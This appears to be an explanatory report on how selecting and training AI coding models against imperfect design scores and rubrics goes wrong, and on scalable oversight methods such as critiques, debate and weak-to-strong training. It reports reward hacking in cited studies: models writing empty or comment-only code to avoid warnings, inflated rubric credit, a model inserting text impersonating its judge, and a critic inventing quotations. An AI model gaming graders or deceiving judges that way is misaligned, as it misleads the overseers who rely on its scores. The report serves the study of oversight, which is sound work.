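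Selection and training both favour high scores, and a design can score highly either because it is good or because the score overrates it. For example, adding `reset` to `OrderDesk` gives the class a perfect cohesion score without separating its two jobs. Programmers rarely add methods just to improve a score, but selecting or training AI for low LCOM scores would favour such methods. A score can therefore be accurate enough to measure ordinary code but become unreliable when AI is selected or trained on it.

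### Choosing the best of 16 designs

Suppose an AI system writes 16 designs for one task, and a developer keeps the one with the highest score, where:

score = true quality + error

This calculation assumes that quality and error are unrelated and that both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The highest of 16 random draws from such a distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the best of 16 designs with a perfect score would raise quality by that amount on average.

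Now suppose the score has a reliability of 0.4. If the variance of quality is 1, the variance of the error is 1.5 and the variance of the score is 2.5. The standard deviation of the score is √2.5 = 1.58, so the winning score is about 1.77 × 1.58 = 2.8 above average. Only 40% of that lead comes from quality, so the gain in quality is 0.4 × 2.8 = 1.12 and the other 1.7 is error.

Random error wastes effort, because a score without error could achieve the same gain with only four or five designs. But the developer still does much better than by picking at random, and can reduce the waste by averaging more experts' scores. With three independent experts, the reliability rises to 0.67 and the gain to 1.44.

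Systematic error has a different effect. Suppose half of the error is a consistent bias toward designs with many small classes, and assume for now that having many small classes is unrelated to quality. The table shows how many standard deviations the winning design is from the average on each property.

| Score used to choose among 16 designs | Gain in true quality | Shift towards small classes |
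|---|---|---|
| Perfect score | 1.77 | 0 |
| One expert, all error random | 1.12 | 0 |
| One expert, half the error a liking for small classes | 1.12 | 0.97 |
| Average of very many experts who share that liking | 1.34 | 1.16 |

Adding experts who share the bias improves quality but also increases the shift towards small classes, because it reduces the random errors that had been weakening selection for both. Training repeats the selection many times, so random errors tend to cancel out while the preference for small classes pushes in the same direction every time.

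This shift does harm once the classes become too small. Suppose a design with *n* classes has a true quality of 4*n* − *n*², and a grader adds 4 points for each class.

| Classes | True quality | Grader's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 3 | 15 |
| 4 | 0 | 16 |
| 5 | −5 | 15 |

If AI systems currently write programs with one or two classes, the grader ranks those programs correctly and would pass any test on existing code. But training AI systems on its scores would lead them to write programs with four classes, which are worse than programs with one.

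Rare, large errors also matter more in a longer search. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) cites a case in which practically empty output scored 100% on a common maintainability formula. If one output in 1,000 were worthless but got a perfect score, the chance of a set containing at least one such output would rise from 1.6% for a set of 16 to 63% for a set of 1,000.

### Programs that rearrange code to raise a score

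Researchers tested design scores as targets long before language models could write software. In search-based refactoring, a program tries many rearrangements of existing code and keeps those that improve chosen metrics, usually coupling and cohesion.

*Search-Based Software Re-Modularization* (Schröder, van der Feltz and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that used design scores to reorganize code at Adyen, a payment company with more than 5.5 million lines of code in hundreds of modules (groups of classes). The program started with random lists of classes to move between modules, then repeatedly combined and altered the best lists. It had four goals: low coupling, high cohesion, few moves and little rebuilding of the software after a change.

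The best cohesion score rose by 205%, or by 530% when the program pursued cohesion alone. Coupling improved by at most 6%. Like the cohesion formula in the Eclipse study, the metric favours small modules. A module with only two classes that use each other gets a perfect score, because it contains every possible dependency. The search raised its score by creating many tiny modules. Schröder and colleagues think it would eventually have put every class in its own module.

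Eleven Adyen developers then reviewed 13 of the suggestions, each involving up to ten moves. They approved none of the proposed new modules. But they agreed that all 13 pointed to real flaws, except for one developer who disagreed about one suggestion. They considered the proposed destination at least partly right in seven cases, and four suggestions were ready to use. In other cases, the developers had plans that the program did not take into account, or wanted to delete the code.

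The search was therefore better at finding problems than at solving them. Even its ability to find problems is uncertain, because the developers did not review randomly chosen classes for comparison, and many classes in a program that large may be in the wrong place.

In *Search-based Refactoring*, Simons, Singer and White (2015) asked whether such searches have suitable targets. Five engineers each drew class diagrams for a cash machine and a cruise booking system, and 49 software engineers each rated one diagram for how understandable, reusable and flexible it was. The researchers compared each of the three ratings with five simple metrics, including the number of classes and the coupling between them. The 15 correlations ranged from −0.27 to 0.20, and none was statistically significant.

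The study is too small to rule out a moderate relationship. The strongest correlation, in which more coupling went with lower understandability, narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.057). If one engineer's rating has a reliability of 0.4, a correlation of −0.27 with the rating corresponds to about −0.43 with real quality. The study also doesn't directly test the output of a search, because the engineers rated diagrams that people had drawn. However, Simons and colleagues cite an earlier search on Apache Ant, an open-source build tool, that did not improve the design in an expert's opinion.

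Choosing a different metric can reverse the direction of the search. In *An experimental search-based approach to cohesion metric evaluation*, Ó Cinnéide, Hemati Moghadam and colleagues (2016) applied automatic refactorings to ten Java programs and recalculated five cohesion metrics after each refactoring. In their first experiment, they compared every pair of metrics across 3,451 refactorings.

| Effect of a refactoring on a pair of cohesion metrics | Share of comparisons |
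|---|---|
| Both improved, both got worse or both stayed the same | 45% |
| One changed and the other stayed the same | 17% |
| One improved and the other got worse | 38% |

The experiment kept only refactorings that improved at least one of the five metrics. This excluded cases where all five got worse, so the results probably understate how often the metrics agree. Still, the conflicts have clear causes. For example, moving a field to a parent class tends to improve Class Cohesion, but it lowers Sensitive Class Cohesion because it separates the field from the methods that use it. A search guided by Class Cohesion would keep making this change even though it lowers Sensitive Class Cohesion.

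Combining several goals has had some success. In *Multi-criteria Code Refactoring using Search-Based Software Engineering* (2015), Ouni, Kessentini and colleagues also considered how much code would change and whether developers had made similar refactorings before. Ten software engineers helped evaluate the results on a large industrial project. The researchers concluded that the suggestions preserved the coherence of the design with an acceptable amount of change. However, preserving a design's coherence is easier than reducing the effort of later work.

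### Selecting and training models on code-quality scores

Kadam reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code, then compared some of the methods in new experiments. The simplest method was to have a model write four programs, discard those that failed the task's tests, and keep the one with the fewest warnings from static analysers, which look for faults without running the code.

This worked fairly well. Across four models, the selection raised an AI judge's average rating for readability and maintainability by 0.31 to 0.74 points on a five-point scale. The judge's ratings played no part in the selection, and they had a correlation of 0.72 with those of two human raters.

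Kadam then trained two versions of Gemma 4, an open model from Google, with reinforcement learning that rewarded programs that passed tests and produced no warnings. The trained models also wrote four programs and kept the best. Cognitive complexity in the table measures how hard a function's branches and loops are to follow.

| Measure | Model | One attempt | Best of four | Training, then best of four |
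|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability warnings per 1,000 lines | Gemma 4 31B | 26.5 | 19.2 | 12.9 |
| | Gemma 4 26B | 28.9 | 20.7 | 14.0 |
| Cognitive complexity per function | Gemma 4 31B | 9.8 | 8.9 | 8.4 |
| | Gemma 4 26B | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| AI judge's rating (1–5) | Gemma 4 31B | 3.74 | 4.48 | 4.51 |
| | Gemma 4 26B | 3.96 | 4.27 | 4.44 |

Training removed about a third of the warnings that remained after choosing the best of four, but the judge's ratings rose by only 0.03 and 0.17 points. Human ratings rose by 0.07, with a margin of error of about 0.26, so the benefit to human readers could be zero or modest. The two human raters didn't know which method had produced each program, but one was the author and the other worked at the same company, so their ratings are weaker evidence than a review by outside maintainers would be.

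A second form of training taught the models to favour whichever of two working programs had fewer warnings. It also reduced warnings, but the judge's rating barely changed for one model and fell slightly for the other. Human ratings were almost the same as for the best of four.

Training may also have reduced correctness. On a well-known set of programming problems, the larger Gemma model solved 96% with one attempt before training and 88% with the best of four attempts afterwards. It showed no comparable loss on contests held after its training data ended. The model may have memorised some of the older problems, or a score of 96% may have had more room to fall than to rise.

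Results are much worse when the reward covers only quality. In an earlier study that Kadam describes, a model trained this way learned to write programs that were empty or contained only comments, since an analyser detects few problems in code that does nothing. Partial fixes can also pass automatic checks. In another study, human reviewers rejected 55% of AI revisions that had satisfied an automatic checker.

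Developers can also train a separate reward model on people's choices between programs. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) recommends this for qualities such as readability and style, which fixed rules often miss. But the model can also learn biases that those people share. For fixing issues in real projects, *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends basing the reward mainly on test results and using learned preferences only as a supplement. This limits the damage from a biased reward model, but it also means that design counts for little in the reward.

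Most published work can't show whether the gains are real. Only 17% of the studies in Kadam's review used human evaluation, and only 11% measured any quality other than correctness and the one they were trying to improve. Kadam also tested 66 published techniques on one model. Of these, 51 improved their target compared with a single attempt, but only one clearly beat choosing the best of several attempts, and about two would be expected to do so by chance.

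### Training on rubrics

Evidence about training on rubrics is more detailed in medicine and science than in software. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to answer questions in both fields. An AI grader checked each answer against a rubric written for that question, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the grader marked as satisfied. Three stronger AI models then served as a reference panel.

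Reward hacking means raising the reward without achieving what it is supposed to measure. To detect it, the researchers took the criteria that the training grader had just started to mark as satisfied and counted how many the whole panel rejected.

| | Weaker grader (GPT-4o-mini) | Stronger grader (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 83% | 92% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 76% | 92% |
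| New credits that the panel rejected, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits that the panel rejected, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

When a model was trained against a grader that agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria, the grader gave it more and more credit for things the panel said were missing, even though that level of agreement might seem good enough for comparing models. On a separate medical benchmark, the score of the model trained with the weaker grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The score of the model trained with the stronger grader was still rising when training ended.

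A stronger grader could not make up for gaps in the rubric. AI judges using the rubric chose answers from the medical model trained with the stronger grader over the original model's on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, they chose the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but conciseness fell by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics rewarded adding material. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and only 9% to checking facts or avoiding faults. Design rubrics could easily have the same imbalance, because it is simple to ask for documentation, new tests and a separate class for text messages, but hard to list every way a program can be needlessly complicated. A model trained on such a rubric might produce a large framework for a small shop that needs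 only a simple program.

These results come from AI judges, not doctors or scientists, and the researchers trained each version only once. The judges may also share a bias toward short answers. But their ratings differed from the rubric scores on factual correctness as well as length, so style alone probably doesn't explain the results.

Bias in the grader can also start this process. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added known biases to AI judges to see when models began to exploit them. They distinguish how easily a model can discover a bias from how much it can gain by exploiting it. A judge's preference for small classes would be easy to discover, because a model's attempts naturally differ in how many classes they use. A bias towards some unusual phrase would have no effect until an attempt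 happened to contain that phrase.

### How well the remedies work

Combining different signals prevents the crudest failures. For example, rewarding passing tests as well as low warning counts stops an empty program from getting the best score. Combining signals helps less when they share a flaw, and a weighted total lets a large gain on one signal offset a loss on another. At Adyen, a search with three goals besides cohesion still tripled cohesion by creating tiny modules.

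Averaging several reward models is another common approach, according to *RubricArmor* (2026), a paper on repairing rubrics. This reduces errors that differ between models but not those they share. Shared errors may be common. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as their strong one, but the kinds of mistakes were the same and occurred in nearly the same proportions. Both graders often accepted an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion. A rubric writer could avoid some of these mistakes by splitting such criteria.

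Blocking criteria prevent trade-offs, because no amount of tidy code makes up for a failed blocker. But they can leave a model with little to learn from. In the earlier example with ten blockers and an 11% pass rate, all the attempts in a group of eight would score zero about 40% of the time, so the scores would not separate better attempts from worse ones. Developers could introduce the blockers gradually, or train on partial scores and apply the blockers only when choosing what to release.

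Held-out graders, which play no part in training, can show when to stop it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training grader's scores with those of a stronger grader from a different model family every 20 steps, using questions from outside the training set. A widening gap between the two is a warning that the model is learning to satisfy the training grader. Mahmoud and colleagues needed such a check because the weaker grader's scores kept rising after the panel's had peaked. They also found a warning sign that takes less compute, based on comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the same answers with and without the rubric in view.

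A held-out grader that uses the same rubric will also miss whatever the rubric leaves out, so at least one held-out grader should judge the work without the rubric. Developers also have to limit how often they act on a held-out grader's results. If they try 16 training runs and release the one that grader scores highest, they have selected for its errors too.

Refreshing the rubric makes it harder for a model to exploit a fixed list of criteria. *Rubric Dropout* randomly leaves out some criteria at each step, which can reduce reliance on any single criterion but can't add missing ones. *RubricArmor* instead repairs faults in the rubric before training begins, much as FrontierCode's maintainers try to cheat their own rubrics to find faults. New faults can still appear as the model's behaviour changes, so someone has to read the model's recent work and add criteria for them.

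That makes periodic expert audits the most important of these remedies, and also the most expensive. An expert could compare programs from before and after training without knowing which is which or seeing the rubric. If experts truly favoured the newer program in 60% of pairs, a developer would need about 200 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting it, which would take 100 hours at half an hour per pair. Assisted critique and debate might make each hour more productive.

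An audit should include many of the highest-scoring programs, because the score's errors are concentrated there. In the best-of-16 example, the scoring errors average to zero across all designs, but the winner's score is too high by 1.7 standard deviations of true quality. A random sample of all 16 designs would mostly miss this error. Experts who share the grader's bias toward small classes would miss it too, so the audit should also have developers add a feature to some of the winning programs and record how long it takes.

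## How scalable oversight methods apply to design

Scalable oversight methods could reduce the expert time that audits need, but the methods are still experimental. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

| Method | What goes in | What the person decides |
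|---|---|---|
| AI-written critique | A program and an AI's list of its faults | Which faults are real, and how much they matter |
| Debate | A program, with one AI arguing for it and another against | Which side is right |
| Decomposition | One large question, divided into smaller ones | The answer to each small question |
| Weak-to-strong training | Verdicts from a weak judge, for a stronger model to learn from | The original verdicts, or how to train the weak judge |

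Most experiments use questions with known answers, so researchers can count how often a method leads to the right verdict. Design questions rarely have known answers.

### AI-written critiques

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that critiques code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs and describe each one. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the same program, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would rank highly.

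Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons on code with naturally occurring errors. It also caught more inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments were more thorough than those working without them, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did alone.

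These results depend on the known bugs. When contractors compared critiques of code without a reference bug, they agreed less about which critique was better, and critics trained only on such comparisons did much worse. Design critiques usually lack a reference too. A reviewer can run a function to see whether it crashes on an empty list, but no test shows whether `OrderDesk` does too much. Researchers could insert design faults, for example by merging `Order` and `Mailer` into one class, but experts would first have to agree that the merged version is worse. CriticGPT's test programs were also short and in single files, so they contained little of the coupling that matters in large projects.

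*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker AI judge decide if a stronger model has correctly solved programming problems or visual puzzles, all with known answers. Adding a critic raised the judge's F-score, averaged over correct and incorrect solutions, by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. Further rounds of argument after the first critique brought no measurable improvement.

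The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairs. Design also lacks the trusted set of verdicts needed to tell whether a critic is better than the judge.

### Debate between two models

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or weaker model decides which is right. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer, which may be wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

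*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on little-known scientific and technical developments. Each question had one true and one false answer, and about half of the judges started with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

| Judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People who read a debate | 41% | 58% |
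| People with a single adviser | 51% | 49% |
| Groups of people who read a debate and used weighted voting | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, with a debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with a debate | 85% | 79% |

The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 was not quite statistically significant. The rise from 41% to 58% was significant, but judges would get 50% by guessing. The exact percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, and with that many, the true accuracy after debate would be anywhere from about 47% to 68%. Debate corrected some mistaken beliefs, but it didn't clearly make individual judges better than chance.

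Debate may be more useful during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used verdicts from a weaker AI judge to train a model to solve mathematics problems. Without a critic, the model learned to add text impersonating the judge, which appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training. The researchers then trained the same model to act as a critic too, rewarding it for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong.

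The critic raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, closing 45% of the gap to a model trained on the correct answers (77.3%). More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling as training continued. This stability would be valuable for design, where a developer without an answer key couldn't tell when to stop training.

When its length was unlimited, the critic also learned to write long arguments, which won almost every time because the judge favoured them. Under a word limit, it still quibbled over ambiguous wording in the questions, and against an even weaker judge it invented quotations. Quibbles about wording rarely won in mathematics, but they might win more often in design, where terms such as "too coupled" are ambiguous. For Kenton and colleagues, the most important open question is whether debate works on tasks whose answers nobody can verify.

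### A dispute about a payment provider

No published experiment appears to have tested debate on a dispute about software design. The example below is hypothetical and shows how the method might apply. Suppose an AI system adds card payments to the shop program, using code supplied by a company called AlphaPay:

```python
# orders.py
class Order:
    # add_item and total as before
    def pay(self, card):
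        self.payment = alphapay.charge(card, self.total())

# refunds.py
def refund(order):
    alphapay.refund(order.payment["alpha_id"])

# reports.py
def total_fees(orders):
    return sum(order.payment["alpha_fee"] for order in orders)
```

One debater argues that `Order` is too tightly coupled to AlphaPay, and proposes a new class, `Payments`, as the only code that deals with AlphaPay. The other argues for keeping the current version because it is simpler. To get claims that can be checked, the judge asks what would happen if the shop used a second provider, BetaPay, for foreign cards.

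The critic predicts edits to all three files. The defender answers that `reports.py` could stay the same if the new code stored BetaPay's fees under the name `alpha_fee`. The judge can confirm that this would work by reading the files. The critic replies that a BetaPay fee called `alpha_fee` would mislead the next programmer, so the debate is now about a specific shortcut and its drawback rather than a vague complaint.

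The judge can then have AI agents add BetaPay to both versions and run tests of payments, refunds and fees. This resembles CodeThread, in which agents built on two versions of the same code, but here the versions differ in how they divide the work. Suppose agents succeed in 6 of 10 attempts on the current version and 9 of 10 on the version with `Payments`. If the designs were equally easy to change, a gap at least that large would occur about 30% of the time. The same success rates over 40 attempts on each version would be convincing, and all 80 attempts would cost about $120 at SlopCodeBench's price of $1.51 per checkpoint.

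| Claim | How to settle it |
|---|---|
| Adding BetaPay requires edits to three existing files | Read the files and see which ones agents edit |
| The change is easier with `Payments` | Have agents make it in both versions and run the tests |
| The shop will want a second provider | Judgment, informed by the owner's plans |
| The extra class is worth having in the meantime | Judgment about the value of simplicity |

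The last two claims can decide the dispute. Suppose `Payments` takes two hours to write, takes another two hours of future readers' time, and saves eight hours if BetaPay arrives. It is worth building if the chance of a second provider is above (2 + 2) / 8 = 50%. Fowler estimates that at least two-thirds of features built ahead of time are unnecessary. That would put the chance at one-third or less, so the shop should wait unless it has specific plans to add one. But if readers would lose only half an hour, the threshold falls to (2 + 0.5) / 8 = 31%, and building the class could be worthwhile even at a chance of one-third.

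Who wins the debate also depends on which change is used as the test. A critic will propose the change that the current design handles worst. The defender could propose adding a feature that only AlphaPay offers, such as payment by instalments, which might take more edits if every request had to pass through `Payments`. The project's owner should therefore list the likely changes before the debate starts.

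### Breaking a judgment into smaller questions

The debate about BetaPay split one question about coupling into several narrower ones. Decomposition does this systematically. A person answers questions that are each easier than the original, and an AI system or a fixed rule combines the answers. Iterated amplification is a version of decomposition that then trains a model on the combined answers.

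*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) applies decomposition to software requirements, before anyone writes the code. The system divides a request for a website into a tree of topics and asks the user to choose or rank options for each. Users can answer that they don't know or don't care, and their answers change the later questions. The system then writes a requirements document. The table shows the average share of the user's requirements that the document met.

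| Model writing the document | No questions | Ordinary conversation | Tree of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% |

The paper's headline improvement of 54% comes from comparing the last two figures for Gemini. The improvement over asking no questions is 19% for Gemini and only 4% for Claude. This experiment also had an answer key, because the researchers wrote a full set of requirements for each of 37 websites in advance, and an AI model that had read them played the user. A real shop owner may not have a settled intention for the questions to uncover, for example about whether to add a second payment provider.

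Some of the smaller questions may be as hard to judge as the original. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out that decomposition helps if each smaller question is easier than the whole, but that experts may still disagree about the answers. Their paper is about AI safety research, but the same problem arises in the BetaPay dispute, where it is easy to count files but harder to predict the shop's plans.

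Combining the answers is also difficult when they depend on the same assumption. Suppose three answers favour `Payments`, and each is three times as likely if `Payments` is the better design than if it isn't. If the odds start even, three independent answers raise them to 27 to 1, a probability of 96%. If all three assume that a second provider is coming, they may provide little more evidence than one answer, which would raise the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods don't handle such shared uncertainty well.

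### Training a strong model on weaker verdicts

In weak-to-strong training, a strong model learns from the verdicts of a weaker model, which stands in for a person supervising a more capable AI. The hope is that the strong model already knows more than its supervisor, and that it can learn from even imperfect verdicts which knowledge to use. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes this as drawing out latent knowledge. In software, junior developers might compare many pairs of programs and pick the one they think is better designed in each. A model that had read a lot of good code might then learn from their choices to recognise good design without copying all their mistakes.

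Researchers measure success by the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

gap recovered = (strong model's accuracy − weak supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − weak supervisor's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the same strong model reaches when it is trained on correct answers. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a strong model that reaches 64% has recovered 4 of the 20 percentage points between them, or 20% of the gap.

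*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), an OpenAI paper, introduced a test that trains a strong model on a weaker model's labels. The test measures how much of the gap the strong model recovers between the weaker model's performance and its own when trained on correct labels. *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) reports that the largest models often recovered more than 50% of this gap on language tasks, but that models rarely recovered more than 20% when predicting which of two answers people prefer. Comparing designs is closer to the second task. The 2023 paper found that an extra stage of training on the text of the answers improved recovery on the preference task by roughly 10–20%.

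Success on one set of preferences may not carry over to another. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained models on one dataset and tested them on others meant to measure the same quality, such as helpfulness. In one case, a strong model beat its weak supervisor by 1.5 percentage points on the first dataset but by only 0.5 on another. A method that kept the strong model's internal representations close to their original state usually helped, but one model trained this way still scored 2.6 points below its supervisor on a new dataset. Similarly, a model trained on verdicts about Java libraries might judge Python web applications poorly.

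All these tests treat some human labels as correct. Without such labels for design, a developer can't calculate the ceiling or tell whether a strong model is right when it disagrees with its supervisor. The strong model may also learn its supervisor's consistent biases, such as a preference for small classes.

### Testing non-experts with AI help

Sandwiching can test any of these methods. Non-experts use the method to supervise a model more capable than they are at a task, then experts judge how well the non-experts did. The model is "sandwiched" between the two groups in ability. In an early experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the model alone or people without it.

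That result may be weak evidence of people's ability to supervise AI. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. This may be because harder questions led to longer conversations. But the researchers suggest that people did well partly by answering when they knew the answer and accepting the model's answer when they didn't. This strategy works less well as models come to know everything their users know.

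Recchia and colleagues also ran two studies on questions outside the participants' expertise. In the first, reading arguments for both answers helped people when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In the second, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. A sandwiching experiment should therefore check whether assisted non-experts do better than someone who simply accepts the AI's verdict.

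Nobody appears to have run such an experiment on software design. One could work as follows:

1. Researchers collect pairs of programs that do the same job and pass the same tests, but have different designs.
2. Five experienced maintainers rate every program independently. The researchers calculate how reliable the average rating is.
3. Junior developers choose the better design in each pair. Some work alone, some read an AI critique and some read a debate. The researchers also record the AI's own choice.
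4. Other developers and AI agents, who haven't seen the ratings, make the same later changes to both programs. The researchers record the time taken and the errors.

Real feature requests that arrived after a certain version of a project would be a good source of changes, because nobody could choose them to favour one design. The project should also be newer than the AI systems' training data, so that the systems can't recall what happened next.

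The second standard helps to interpret agreement with the panel:

| Assisted juniors' choices match the panel | Their choices predict easier changes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The method passes on useful expert judgment |
| Yes | No | The method passes on the experts' tastes, or the test changes were unrepresentative |
| No | Yes | The juniors noticed something the panel missed |
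| No | No | The method failed |

The experiment would need about 360 independent judgments in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in agreement from 60% to 70%.

### Where expert time does most good

Reviewers are already giving less attention to each line of code. Bodkin and colleagues analysed pull requests from 224 organisations that publish AI software. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate on pull requests with signs of AI use, and to 46% on others. Reviewers may be writing roughly as many comments as before, on nearly three times as much code.

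*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of merged agent pull requests that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the rate for human work. But for many agent pull requests, the only reviewer is the developer who ran the agent. Whether agent code gets more or less independent review than human code depends on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer.

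People don't automatically use limited review time well. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), most people asked to oversee an AI system that graded students' tests began by regrading every test themselves. They later found it more manageable to check some tests and look closely at extreme cases.

Software decisions that are hard to reverse deserve the most attention. A team can move the AlphaPay code into its own class in an afternoon. But if the shop stores two years of orders with fields called `alpha_id` and `alpha_fee`, changing the format means converting every old record and updating every program that reads those records. An expert should review the stored format before the first sale and can review the division into classes later. Zhou and colleagues make a similar case for settling unclear requirements before an AI system commits to a direction.

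Expert review can save much more work when it goes to decisions that are hard to reverse. Suppose an expert has time to review 20 of a project's 500 pull requests, and 20 of the 500 involve such decisions. One in ten pull requests has a serious design fault, and the expert notices 60% of these faults. Fixing one later takes 40 hours if the decision is hard to reverse and one hour otherwise. On average, reviewing 20 random pull requests would save about 3 hours of later work, while reviewing the 20 that are hard to reverse would save 48. In practice, someone has to recognise which ones those are, and a change to a stored format may look like a minor edit.

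Setting standards can also save experts time, because one rule applies to every later change. After the payment dispute, the expert might decide that only one file may mention AlphaPay, and a simple automatic check could enforce this rule. Like rubrics, such rules need occasional review. Mandl and Mandl (2026), in *AI-driven Software Development*, expect people to do more of this kind of work, setting goals and approving results, although they base this on an argument and one case study.

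Random audits save less work directly, but they show whether the rules and AI reviewers are missing faults. If 10% of pull requests have a serious fault, Bodkin and colleagues' figures imply that 22 random audits have a 90% chance of including at least one faulty pull request. If the expert notices only 60% of the faults, 38 audits are needed for the same chance of finding one. Small samples can't measure the fault rate precisely. Two faults in 22 audits would be compatible with a true rate from 1% to 29%.

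AI critics can help choose what to audit. CriticGPT found problems in some ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". People who read its critiques of these answers agreed that there was a serious problem 24% of the time, while second reviewers without critiques rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. Part of the difference may come from the critiques persuading people, so a project should keep some random audits and have the auditor look at the code before reading the AI's comments.

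It is less clear that disputed cases are worth an expert's time. If AI reviewers disagree because two designs are nearly equal, experts may disagree too, and choosing the worse one does little harm. An expert can contribute more when the dispute depends on something the reviewers don't know, such as the shop's plans for BetaPay, or when the decision would be hard to undo.

Many of the developers whose views Agarwal and colleagues collected favoured a similar approach to review, with human approval for risky changes and automatic checks for routine ones. They expected that requiring people to review everything would cause delays. These are opinions, many from enthusiasts or companies that sell AI tools, and the researchers present their theory as something for others to test.

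### Judging design by its consequences

One view is that people can observe what happens when someone changes the code, so they don't need to agree about good design. Bowkis and colleagues note that in most fields, later work exposes mistakes that reviewers missed. Software teams can usually undo a bad change, and a poor division into classes more often causes delay than disaster. AI agents make this approach more practical because a team can have them try next year's likely changes now.

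The opposing view is that real consequences come too late and trials depend on guesses about the future. By the time BetaPay arrives, AI systems may have copied the AlphaPay calls into 50 more files. A trial could reveal the problem earlier, but only if someone thought to test a second provider. A trial with agents could also miss problems that affect only people. No trial can determine how much extra complexity the shop should accept today to make a change easier next year.

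Some consequences are hard to see even after the fact. Agarwal and colleagues describe a worry among developers about "comprehension debt", which builds up when a team merges code that nobody has understood. An AI agent may keep changing the code smoothly until something breaks that it can't fix. Bodkin and colleagues propose checking for this directly, with audits in which the people responsible for a piece of work explain its design without AI help. If they couldn't, any release that depended on the work would be delayed. Nobody has tried these audits. The results would depend on the people as well as the code, since someone who has worked on a tangled program for ten years may be able to explain it perfectly.

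The case for relying on consequences is strongest when changes are frequent, failures are visible and mistakes are easy to undo, as with most of the shop program. It is weaker for the code that AI companies use to build new models. Bodkin and colleagues report that AI writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They warn that a flaw in this code can carry over into a model, where it may be impossible to detect and fixing it means retraining the model.
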